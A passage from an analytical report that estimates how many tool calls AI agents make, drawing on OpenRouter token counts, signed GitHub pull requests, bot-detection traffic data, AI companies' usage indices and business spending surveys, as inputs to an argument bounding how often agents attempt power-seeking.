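This method only works if the cache catches every repeated token, but it misses some, and those count as new, which makes sessions look shorter than they were. Companies keep cached text for a limited time, and some manage it better than others. Between January and September, the cached share of agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose from near 60% to almost 90%. Over the same months, the share of agents' prompt tokens cached by the median company serving models through OpenRouter rose from 44% to 85%. Most of the rise in the overall cached share may therefore come from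 better caching rather than from changes in how agents behave.

An opening context shared by several sessions has the opposite effect. If a company starts a thousand short sessions with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions, the cache could serve nearly all of that text from the second session on. A high cached share is decent evidence that agents produced the tokens, but weak evidence about how many steps they took.

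### From 600 trillion tokens to tool calls

Agentic keys used 76% of 790 trillion tokens in October, which is 600 trillion. Dividing by the tokens per tool call gives the number of calls:

| Tokens per tool call | Basis | Tool calls in October |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Short jobs; the bug fix used about 22,000 | 30 billion |
| 58,000 | Copilot, from the smaller of its two token totals | 10 billion |
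| 123,000 | Copilot, from the larger total | 5 billion |

The middle row is the best single guess, although Copilot is a coding agent and OpenRouter's customers also use agents for other things. The smaller Copilot total at least comes from the same table as the number of tool calls. The lowest token figure would suit traffic made up of short jobs, such as looking up an order or sorting an email. But long sessions use so many more tokens than short ones that they tend to make up most of any total, which makes 30 billion look high.

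The average has to be all tokens divided by all tool calls, because averaging the per-session figures gives the wrong answer. In a made-up example with the same *C* and *d* as before, 90 sessions of 15 steps and 10 sessions of 100 steps use 165 million tokens for 2,350 steps, or about 70,000 per step. The average of the hundred per-session figures is only 42,500, and dividing the total by that gives 3,880 steps, which is 65% too many. A researcher with a small set of traces can easily make this mistake, because the per-session average is the natural figure to report.

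The tokens that models write give a partly independent check, because they include no re-reading. They made up about 1% of agentic tokens, or around 6 trillion in October. The median Copilot call wrote 247 tokens. If that were also the average on OpenRouter, there would have been about 24 billion calls, but the average is surely higher, because a few calls write whole files and reasoning adds more tokens. An average of 600 tokens would give 10 billion calls, and 1,200 would give 5 billion. These estimates are also uncertain, since "around 1%" could mean anything from about 0.5% to 1.5%, but they fall in a similar range.

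(Copilot's own total for written text is no help here. Its 39.3 billion tokens come to 52 per model call, and a median of 247 requires an average of at least half that, so one of the two figures must be wrong or cover something different.)

Agents made between 5 and 30 billion tool calls through OpenRouter, a single gateway, in October, and probably closer to 10 billion. At the 7.6 to 10.8 tool calls per turn found in the coding datasets, 10 billion calls would be roughly 1 to 1.4 billion turns, which is closer to the figure the restraint argument depends on.

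Multiplying the October figure by twelve would greatly overstate the number of calls made in 2026, because OpenRouter's traffic in January was about a twenty-fifth of October's. The growth in calls is also uncertain. Agent tokens rose 14-fold between February and August, but if the average session had lengthened from 15 steps to 100, that token growth would mean actions rose only fourfold. No such change is on record, but token totals alone cannot rule it out.

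Free offers can also change the total quickly. 一色 points out that two of the ten most-used models in early September were free, and that a free model from an unnamed developer reportedly reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its late-August release. Tool calls made by free models still count as actions, but a sudden jump in one month's total may disappear as soon as the offer ends.

### Scaling up from one gateway

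OpenRouter is a small part of the market, so its totals are often scaled up to estimate worldwide use. In SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, puts its traffic at about 28 trillion tokens a week, "roughly 1 percent of all global inference" (inference means running AI models). If that share held in October, 10 billion tool calls on OpenRouter would mean a trillion worldwide, but if the true share were 2%, the total would be 500 billion.

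The 1% is an estimate by an executive of the company. The article doesn't explain how it was calculated, but it is plausible for the time. Google alone was processing over 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 220 trillion a week, according to Google's own figure, quoted in Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day*. OpenRouter handled about 4.9 trillion in the week of 8 September 2025, so its share of the world's tokens was then at most about 2%.

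The share has probably changed since Clark gave it. OpenRouter passed 25 trillion tokens a week around May 2026, so his figure of 28 trillion dates from about then. By October it was handling about 178 trillion a week, more than six times as much. Its share would still be 1% if worldwide use had grown just as fast, but 6.4% if worldwide use had not grown at all, which would lower the multiplier from 100 to 16. The worldwide count is therefore between 160 billion and a trillion tool calls. Allowing for the uncertainty in tokens per call widens the range to between about 80 billion and 3 trillion.

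Multiplying also assumes that agents use 76% of tokens everywhere, as they do on OpenRouter. Clark's 1% is OpenRouter's share of all AI use, including ordinary chat. If agents used only 20% of the world's tokens in October, and OpenRouter still carried 1% of the total, the worldwide count would be about 270 billion calls instead of a trillion.

OpenRouter's customers differ from AI users as a whole. SaaStr suggests that the platform is a fair proxy for global trends because half its volume comes from the United States and half from elsewhere, but that only addresses geography. Creative writing and coding are the largest sources of tokens on the platform, according to a16z's *State of AI*, and about 60% of its tokens go to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An office worker using an assistant built into a spreadsheet, or a developer with a Claude Code subscription, usually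 won't go through a gateway such as OpenRouter.

Another way to check the estimate of a trillion tool calls a month is to work out how many users it implies. The average Copilot user made 242 tool calls a week in June. At that rate, a trillion calls in October would require more than 900 million users. Fewer would be needed if many of the calls came from agents that run on a schedule or from developers running several agents at once. Even so, 900 million seems high enough to suggest that the multiplier is too large.

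Another comparison needs no multiplier. In the week ending 8 June, OpenRouter handled 44.6 trillion tokens for all its customers. In about the same week, Copilot's agent in the United States sent 44.9 trillion tokens to its models, by the smaller of the two totals. One coding product in one country used about as many tokens as the whole gateway handled, so the world total must be several times either figure. How many times is still a guess, and OpenRouter's count is safer to use as a minimum for one gateway than as a sample of the world.

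### Why Google's totals do not convert

Google has reported some of the largest token totals of any company, with 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and over 980 trillion that July. By October 2026, OpenRouter's monthly total had reached 790 trillion, not far from Google's total fifteen months earlier. Dividing Google's 980 trillion tokens in the same way would give a meaningless estimate of 17 billion tool calls.

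Google counted tokens "across our surfaces", meaning all its products, from search and email to the API that outside programs use, and gave no split between them. A model that summarises a web page for someone searching reads thousands of tokens without acting as an agent. The July 2025 total would contain about 170 million tool calls if agents used 1% of Google's tokens, and more than 8 billion if they used half. The announcement gives no basis for choosing between these estimates. On OpenRouter, outsiders can at least start from the three labels and debate them.

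Adding Google's total to OpenRouter's can also count some tokens twice, because OpenRouter passes some requests on to Google's models.

Microsoft's figure for Foundry, the service through which businesses call AI models from their own software, covers a narrower range of uses. Tunguz quotes Microsoft as saying Foundry processed over 100 trillion tokens in one quarter of 2025, half of them in the last month. This total probably includes fewer tokens from uses such as search summaries, but estimating actions from it still requires the share of tokens used by agents, which Microsoft did not give. The share of tokens that were cached would be a partial substitute, and the amount of text the models wrote would allow the check used for OpenRouter. A company that runs the models could count tool requests directly instead of estimating them from tokens, because each request passes through its servers.

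## Counting from outside: public code and website traffic

People without access to a company's logs can still count agents by the traces they leave on other people's systems. Coding agents often sign the code they write, and website operators can sometimes identify a visitor as an agent. Unlike tokens, these traces record something that happened outside the model. But much agent work leaves no trace, and crawlers and impostors leave traces that look much like an agent's.

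### Signed pull requests

Nearly all the public evidence on code comes from GitHub. A programmer who wants to change a shared project usually opens a pull request, a proposed change made up of one or more commits that others can inspect before somebody merges it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* counts the public GitHub pull requests and commits that carry the mark of any of 30 coding agents.

| Agent | Marked pull requests in a week, early November 2026 | Marked commits and pull requests up to 9 June 2026 | What identifies them |
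|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.7 million | 180.6 million | A credit line that the agent adds |
| Codex | 293,000 | 5.1 million (pull requests only) | Pull requests opened by its cloud service |
| Cursor | 115,000 | 14.8 million | A credit line that the agent adds |
| Jules (Google) | 17,194 | 1.3 million | The agent's own bot or workflow |
| Devin (Cognition) | 12,036 | 427,000 | The agent's own bot or workflow |
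| GitHub Copilot | 10,021 | 4.3 million | The agent's own bot or workflow |

The six agents opened about 2.1 million marked pull requests in the week, and Claude Code opened almost 80% of them. The June column counts both commits and pull requests, so one pull request with ten signed commits could add eleven to the total.

Amplifying treats its counts for Copilot, Jules and Devin as exact, because a bot account is easy to search for. Its other counts are estimates, and it warns that large ones can vary by 30 to 40% from one run to the next. A 30% change in Claude Code's figure would add or remove about 500,000 pull requests a week, more than the other five agents opened together. Real activity also varies from week to week, so multiplying one week's count by 52 would give an unreliable annual total. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* gives Jules 27,021 pull requests for a week in late October, which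 means its exact count fell by more than a third in about two weeks.

Adding up the agents' separate totals counts some work more than once. Of 92 recent commits credited to Cline, a smaller coding agent, 13 also credited Claude or Copilot. CodeRabbit, an agent that reviews code, sometimes opens a new pull request to fix another agent's work, so one job produces two pull requests.

### What the signatures miss

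The undercount is much larger than the double counting. Amplifying searches only public projects, so it misses code that companies keep private. Developers can also switch the credit line off, or lose it when they squash a pull request's commits into one. Some agents work entirely under the developer's own name, so the search can't find their work.

The Codex estimate covers only pull requests opened by the cloud service, not what the agent does on a developer's own machine. Codex gets 10.9 million downloads a week from npm, a public library of software packages, against 8.2 million for Claude Code, yet it has only a sixth as many marked pull requests. Many people install Claude Code by another route, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the estimate misses a lot of Codex work. Copilot's number is even less representative, because it counts only the pull requests from Copilot's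 own bot, about 10,000 a week, while the agent in developers' editors ran 13.5 million sessions in one June week in the United States alone.

GitHub can see private projects as well as public ones. Its yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), puts the share of pull requests that agents started at over 40% in September, up from 17% in March. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), that was 110 million pull requests in one month. The count of public pull requests marked as agents' work is about 9.2 million a month, a twelfth of that.

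A rough calculation splits the gap into two parts. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 22% of 3,652 recent public pull requests. If 9.2 million is 22% of the public total, there are about 41 million public pull requests a month, against up to 275 million on all of GitHub (110 million ÷ 40%), so leaving out private projects makes the count almost seven times smaller. The remaining factor of 1.8 is the ratio of 40% to 22%. Agent work that carries no mark would explain all of it if agents were as active in public projects as in private ones, but companies with private code may use agents more. The two counts are also more than a month apart, and GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has some reason to prefer a high figure.

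Commit totals are an even looser guide because they cover every author, human or not. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports 7.4 billion commits on GitHub in September, up from 1.4 billion in April. If agents had made all 6 billion of the additional commits, that would be about 55 for every pull request they started. That seems too many, so other kinds of automation probably account for part of the rise.

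### From a pull request to tool calls

The number of tool calls behind a pull request varies enormously. The date-parser bug fix would have taken six tool calls in total if the agent had also uploaded its commit and opened a pull request. Some real pull requests are that small. Of 500 pull requests that Amplifying sampled from the agent of Vercel, a web-hosting company, 498 installed Vercel's own tools for measuring site traffic or speed.

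Most pull requests are probably bigger. @IT reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file. Sessions averaged 111 tool calls in SWE-chat and about 100 in *TraceLab*, so a pull request that takes one session involves roughly a hundred calls, and one that takes three sessions involves about three hundred.

| Tool calls per pull request | Marked public pull requests (9.2 million a month) | GitHub's count for September (110 million) |
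|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55 million | 660 million |
| 100 | 920 million | 11 billion |
| 300 | 2.8 billion | 33 billion |

The middle row assumes one session per pull request, which is a guess, since a developer may open several in one session. Its figure of 11 billion is close to the estimated 10 billion tool calls through OpenRouter in October, but adding the two would count some calls twice, because some agents that open pull requests reach their models through OpenRouter.

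None of these rows includes sessions that end without a pull request, such as a search through unfamiliar code or an attempt that the developer throws away. For estimating effects, the table also includes too many pull requests, because those that nobody merges leave the project unchanged. In Amplifying's data, developers merged 91% of Claude Code's pull requests, 62% of Jules's and 33% of Vercel's.

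### DataDome's 25 billion requests

Websites record every request, meaning each message in which a browser or program asks for a page or sends something, such as a completed form. DataDome, which sells software that detects and blocks bots, counts the requests reaching its customers' sites. It recorded nearly 25 billion requests of "AI agent traffic" in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Someone could cite this figure as proof of "billions of agent actions".

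| Part of DataDome's count | Requests |
|---|---|
| All "AI agent traffic", July to September | nearly 25 billion |
| Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer, July to September | 12.4 billion |
| Agentic browsers, August | 12.5 million |
| Agentic browsers, September | 58.2 million |

Two Meta crawlers, programs that work through lists of web addresses and copy or index what they find, made 49.7% of the requests. ClaudeBot and GPTBot, which collect pages for Anthropic and OpenAI, were also among the largest sources. No model decides page by page what a crawler does next, so crawlers have no opportunity to seek power, and a count of agent actions should exclude their requests.

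Agentic browsers, in which a model clicks, types and moves between pages on a user's behalf, are what people usually mean by an agent on the web. Their 58.2 million requests in September are about 0.7% of an average month's "AI agent traffic" in that quarter. If September was busier than average, their share of that month's traffic is lower. The label has been the same for some time. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counted 17.7 billion "AI agent requests" from April to June as agentic traffic.

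Another part of the 25 billion is harder to classify. A chatbot may fetch several web pages to answer a question, and each fetch is arguably a read-only tool call. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, attributes 3.8% of all bot visits to these fetchers, which it calls AI assistants, and about 24% to crawlers and data suppliers working for AI companies. At that ratio, DataDome's total would include about 3.4 billion fetches. HUMAN Security, another company that sells bot protection, found a larger share in 2025. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), scrapers that collect data for immediate use made about a third of AI-driven traffic on HUMAN's network. A third of DataDome's total would be 8 billion. A count that includes fetches might therefore reach 3 to 8 billion actions for the quarter, nearly all of them reading public pages.

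HUMAN Security's own headline number has a similar problem. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's finding that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. That growth started from a tiny base. Agents still made up only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, and HUMAN described their volume as millions of requests a month on a network that handles trillions of interactions a week.

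### Muse and the sensitive pages

Most of the growth in DataDome's browser category in September came from agents that already existed, but a third of the month's traffic came from Muse, a new personal agent from Meta that works in a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud. DataDome counted 29.1 million requests from Muse between 22 September and 3 October, its first twelve days of full availability. Its traffic rose and fell over the day, as it would if people were giving it jobs but not if it were running a scheduled crawl.

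In a sample of those requests, 8.9% went to what DataDome calls sensitive pages: login, payment, account creation, shopping cart and form pages. Forms received 81% of these sensitive requests, or about 72 of every 1,000 requests in the sample. Login pages received about 9 per 1,000, and payment, account creation and cart pages received about 8 per 1,000 combined.

The 8.9% therefore depends heavily on what counts as a form. The published figures do not separate visa applications from newsletter sign-up boxes, and without forms the sensitive share is about 1.7%. An agent can also reach a page without acting on it, for example by opening a payment page and handing over to its user.

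DataDome has a commercial reason to stress risk, and its customers, which pay for protection, probably get more logins and purchases than the average site. A sales motive is less likely to explain why its browser count is so small compared with its headline total.

### Agents that look like people, and bots that look like agents

Most web agents do not identify themselves, which makes them hard to count. PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, while Perplexity's Comet looks like an ordinary browser and Claude's browser extension looks like Chrome with an extension installed. Muse signs only some of its requests, and Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* cites a DataDome finding that half arrived unsigned on 10 November. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions,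 Arkose says*, reports that Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw from July to September. Security companies try to identify the rest by their behaviour, so any agent that behaves enough like a person is counted as human.

Overcounts can be just as large. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Cequence found 414,210 visits to one online marketplace by bots that posed as AI agents while testing stolen passwords. By comparison, Cequence's sample of agent visits held 281,627. In a later Cequence index, 63% of the visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents were probes for files that might contain passwords or keys. Agent names are self-reported, so this is not evidence of how Perplexity's real agents behave.

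The growth of agent traffic to login pages is especially hard to interpret because other software can impersonate agents. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports that DataDome saw AI bot traffic to login pages rise more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. Some of that traffic will be assistants checking orders for their users, but some may be password-testing software using a well-known agent's name, and a single request can look the same in both cases.

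### Which agents people use, and what for

The best public figures on computer-use agents, which work a browser or desktop by clicking and typing, come from HUMAN's monthly reports. These leave out crawlers and give each agent's share of requests. Total requests in October were about eight times August's, so setting August's total at 100 shows how much each agent's traffic changed:

| Agent | Share in August | Share in October | October requests (August total = 100) |
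|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | – | 59% | 472 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 19.8% | 15.9% | 127 |
| Codex browser tools | 7.3% | 14.0% | 112 |
| Comet | 40.7% | 3.6% | 29 |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 22% | 3.5% | 28 |

Claude's share fell from 22% to 3.5% while its traffic grew by about a quarter, so a falling share doesn't on its own show that people are giving up an agent. Comet did lose traffic, by about 30%. These figures measure requests, not users, and one person who sets Muse a long shopping task may generate more requests than a hundred people who each ask Comet a single question.

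DataDome's ranking differs somewhat from HUMAN's. In September, ChatGPT's cloud browser was the busiest agent on DataDome's network, while Muse already led on HUMAN's, with 40% against 28.5%. DataDome saw Comet's traffic fall by 65% from July to September, while HUMAN's shares imply a fall of about 23%. Total agentic traffic grew 4.7-fold from August to September on one network and about threefold on the other. Differences of this size are normal because each company sees only its own customers' sites, and they are a good reason not to treat any one network as a sample of the web.

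People mostly use these agents to look things up. In August, 80% of agent requests went to product and search pages, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). Account pages took 7.1%, login pages 5.5% and checkout or payment pages 2.1%. By October, the product and search share had risen to 85% and the checkout share had fallen to 1.9%. Total traffic grew so fast that requests to checkout pages still rose about sevenfold over the two months.

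HUMAN suggests that users prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent manage the account. That may be right, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Comet and the Claude extension, which together made over 60% of August's requests, run in the user's own browser, where the user is often already logged in. An agent there can act on an account without visiting a login page, so the login share understates how many agents have access to credentials.

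Cequence measures the share of visits in which an agent takes action, meaning it signs in, books, buys, pays or manages an account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports a share of 13% for established agents in November, up from 1.4% in May. The share rose ninefold largely because read-only visits fell 73%, while visits with an action grew 3.4-fold. Muse took action on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days.

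The 51% figure and DataDome's 8.9% for the same agent can both be right because the first is a share of visits and the second is a share of requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 visits of ten page requests each, and logs in once during 50 of them. It took action on 50% of its visits and sent 5% of its requests to a login page. Tool calls are closer to requests than to visits, so the request figure is the better one to apply to a count of actions. The visit figure suits the restraint argument better when a visit, like a coding session, is closer to one independent trial.

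| Measure | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN, checkout and payment pages, October | Request | 1.9% |
| HUMAN, account, login, checkout and payment pages, August | Request | 14.7% |
| DataDome, Muse on sensitive pages | Request | 8.9% |
| Cequence, established agents taking action, November | Visit | 13% |
| Cequence, Muse taking action, first 30 days | Visit | 51% |
| Arkose, customers with agents on logins, registrations or checkouts | Customer | over 65% |

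The Arkose figure is the highest but the least useful for counting agent activity, because a bank with one agent login in the quarter counts the same as a bank with a million.

Browser agents made roughly 127 to 150 million requests on DataDome's network in October, based on two estimates. Applying HUMAN's 2.6-fold growth to DataDome's 58.2 million requests for September gives about 150 million. The lower estimate is based on Muse, which averaged 2.4 million requests a day in its first twelve days, or 75 million over a month. If Muse made 59% of all browser-agent requests, as on HUMAN's network, the total was about 127 million. Copilot's editor agent made about 3.4 billion tool calls a month in the United States at its June rate, more than twenty times as many. The true ratio is uncertain because DataDome protects only part of the web, and because requests and tool calls do not match one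 to one. A single click can set off several requests, and scrolling may set off none.

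## Reading economic usage indices and business surveys

The traces agents leave in public code and on websites show little about who set them to work, or why. AI companies fill part of that gap with economic indices, which are regular reports that sort usage by occupation and type of task. Economists add spending data and surveys. These sources help break a total down into categories such as programming and customer service. They seldom show what an agent did or had permission to do, because they count conversations, users or companies instead of tool calls.

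### How Anthropic matches conversations to jobs

The best known of these publications is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers the use of Claude. Its June 2026 edition was still the newest in mid-November. The method has three main steps:

1. Anthropic takes a sample of conversations. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million from one week in February, covering its chat product, Claude.ai, and its API. Since the June edition, it has sampled a slice of traffic every day.
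2. An automated classifier matches each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks that belong to them.
3. Anthropic adds up the matches to get each task's share of usage, and links the tasks to the wages of the people who usually do them.

The bug fix, which involves four tool calls, would probably count as a software developer's task of correcting errors in a program. A chat with no tool calls, in which Claude only explained the error and the developer changed the line by hand, would probably count as the same task.

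A match also identifies the type of work, not the user's occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) draws on more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Among messages about tasks specific to one occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Anthropic found a similar mismatch in a survey of Claude users. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

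The shares don't measure volume. The million conversations in the March edition are a sample, and Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations it drew them from. Even with a total from another source, a reader would have to account for large differences in conversation length. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that a work conversation about building an app typically uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while one that produces an explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. In a hypothetical sample of 17 explanations and 5 apps, the explanations would be over three times as common, but the apps would use over four times as many tokens.

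The API figures can also count one coding job as many tasks, because Claude Code splits the job into many API calls and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. The bug fix, with its five model calls, could enter the index five times under several different tasks.

### "Automation" and the autonomy rating

Anthropic also sorts each conversation into one of five patterns, which it groups into automation and augmentation. The automation patterns are directive conversations, where the user hands over a job such as translating a document, and feedback loops, where the user sends the result back for changes. The augmentation patterns are working on a task with Claude in stages, asking Claude to check the user's own work, and learning about a subject.

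Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The conversation counts as automation even though the user reads and responds to every draft. A conversation can also count as augmentation while an agent does a lot of unwatched work between two messages, because the five patterns describe how the user and Claude talk to each other.

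| | Somebody approves or watches | Nobody approves or watches |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | A user reads each draft of an email and asks for changes | A program sends Claude customer complaints overnight, and Claude issues refunds |
| Augmentation | A developer works through a design with Claude and approves each edit | A developer discusses a project with an agent every evening, then leaves it running until morning |

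An index that reports only the size of the two rows cannot show how activity divides between the columns.

The automation share can also change for reasons unrelated to supervision. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. By February 2026, the API share had fallen sharply. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. That would fit the growth of Claude Code, whose calls made up a large part of the API sample by then. Anyone using the share to measure unsupervised work would have concluded that businesses had begun supervising their agents much more closely.

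The autonomy rating sounds more relevant to the restraint argument. Anthropic (2026) introduced it in January as one of several measures it gets by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. It rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Apps, games and presentations get the highest ratings, while calculations and translations get the lowest because the request largely determines the answer.

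Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points more than chats in the June edition. About a third of that difference came from a different mix of work, and the rest arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. With blog posts, for example, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt. Claude Code users also chose more powerful models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet model, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

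A high rating does not imply a high permission level. "Pay this invoice" leaves almost nothing to decide and should get a rating near 1, although it moves money. "Make me a game" leaves most decisions to Claude but may only produce a file on the user's computer. Readers also cannot convert an average rating into a share of unsupervised actions. For example, a 3 does not mean that Claude worked alone 60% of the time.

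### Chat users and business customers

In the June edition, Anthropic groups ordinary chats with conversations in Cowork, its agent for general office work. The most common result was an explanation, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and personal guidance at 11%. Conversational answers and written documents each made up about a third of the total, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Most conversations therefore produced something for a person to read, and the agent probably played a small part in them.

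Business customers reach Claude mainly through the API, where usage is concentrated in fewer tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic in February, against 19% on Claude.ai. Anthropic noticed that the shares of two kinds of API work had at least doubled in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing investments.

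Both may have real consequences, depending on what the customer's software does after Claude drafts an email or proposes an investment. The software may send the email or place the order automatically, or it may show a draft to an employee. Anthropic's labels are the same in either case. They also cover only requests that customers send to Anthropic directly, which leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service.

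### OpenAI's studies

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex up to June 2026. All six researchers have ties to OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all the figures come from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot check them.

A footnote gives the most useful figures for counting actions. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. About 40% of turns with Codex, a coding agent, therefore involved no action, twice the share in Copilot's logs.

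ChatGPT probably had more tool-using turns than Codex in total. Tools were used in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, so ChatGPT would need only 2.8 times as many turns overall, and fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Many of ChatGPT's tool-using turns were presumably web searches. A count limited to products sold as "agents" would miss them, even if it included read-only actions.

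Johnston and colleagues also use a classifier to sort Codex requests by type of work, based on the result the user asked for rather than the tools Codex used. A request in the "application management" category could involve reading a settings file on a laptop or restarting a service that customers depend on.

How much businesses appear to use agents depends heavily on the measure:

| Group | Used Codex at least once in four weeks | Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT wrote |
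|---|---|---|
| People on personal plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People on business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The second row can be fairly summarized as either "fewer than one business user in five uses an agent" or "agents write most of the text". Averages can differ just as much. Codex wrote 26.8% of the text for the average engineer on a business plan, but 88.3% of all the text for engineers as a group, because those who use Codex use it heavily. The group figure is better for splitting up a total, but text is a poor measure of actions. An agent may write a long report with one tool call, while checking fifty files takes fifty tool calls and very little writing.

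Growth figures need similar care. The share of personal users who sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This is a share of people, not of requests, so someone who sent one such request among five hundred small ones counts in full. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December, reports that business users sent 3.5 times as many requests to its frontier models in late November as in April. They sent only 1.4 times as many requests to all models, so much of the increase came from people switching models.

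OpenAI's closest measure of access is plugin use, which it reports in *From assistance to execution* (2026). Plugins can connect an agent to a company's data and tools, such as its customer records. Each week, 21% of active users at the heaviest-using tenth of firms used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms. Some plugins may only read data and others may change it, but OpenAI does not separate the two.

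Microsoft's closest equivalent is the Copilot study by Liu and colleagues, which counts tool calls but doesn't break them down by kind of work. Combining it with OpenAI's or Anthropic's task shares requires assuming that the companies' customers do similar work. That assumption is risky even for coding agents. About 20% of Codex's users in June were knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

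### Who pays for the tokens

The AI Index from Ramp, a payments company, measures AI use by what businesses spend, using transactions from Ramp's own customers. Ramp says a related index covers more than 50,000 American businesses that use its corporate cards and bill payments.

In October 2026, 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Most of them were technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. If the index covers about 50,000 businesses, the top 1% is roughly 500 firms.

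| Businesses, ranked by AI spending | Median spending per employee per month, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Median business | $16.32 |

The top figure is the least reliable because it rests on few firms. The October figure is 42% higher than the $7,205 that Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported for August. Ramp also revised its July estimate from about $7,400 to $8,000 when more transactions arrived. But no plausible revision would close the gap of more than 600-fold between the top and the middle.

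The gap between heavy-using and typical firms is smaller in OpenAI's data than in Ramp's. OpenAI's top tenth of firms by usage produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June, while Ramp's top tenth spent 49 times as much per employee as the median firm. The gaps differ partly because Ramp divides by all employees, including those who never use AI.

Spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

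This matters for claims about "agents in general". If actions were divided the way spending is, most of the evidence in a clean record would come from coding agents at a few hundred technology companies. Customer-service agents would account for 0.133 × *N* of the actions in a record of *N*, so the upper limit on how often those agents try to gain power would be 7.5 times as high as the total suggests. At June's share, it would be 125 times as high. Agents at the same company also tend to share tools, instructions and safeguards, so their actions are less like independent trials.

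Activity could be less concentrated than spending. Ramp suggests that customer-service work suits cheaper models. If customer-service tokens cost a fifth as much as everyone else's (an invented figure), customer service's 13.3% of spending would buy 43% of the tokens. Some of the top 1% may also be buying tokens for products they sell to others, and a reader of the newsletter asked Ramp how many do this. A start-up whose coding agent serves ten thousand companies appears in the data as one firm.

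Other use is missing altogether. The podcast AI-Curious mentions Copilot and Gemini, which companies often get bundled with other software, and personal accounts that employees expense. GitHub bills its customers for Copilot, so the hundreds of millions of tool calls Copilot makes each week have little effect on a measure of payments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, while the average price of a token fell by 21%. If all that money went on tokens, they bought about 29% more of them.

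### Surveys and the wording of the question

Surveys and adoption rates are even further from a count of actions, because a firm counts once however much it uses AI. Ramp reports that 56.8% of businesses paid for AI in October. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were "scaling" agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

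The three figures describe different things:

| Source | Who is included | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, 56.8% | Businesses that use Ramp | A payment for AI |
| Census Bureau, 22% | American firms | The firm's own report that it uses AI |
| McKinsey, 40% | Large firms | The firm's own report that it is scaling agents |

The Census figure is the best guide to the whole economy, and its growth is meaningful because the survey question stayed the same. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, and a business counts as a user even if it pays for only one small subscription. Ramp's rates for individual AI companies can't be added together because some businesses pay more than one. In October, 44.8% of businesses in its data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both.

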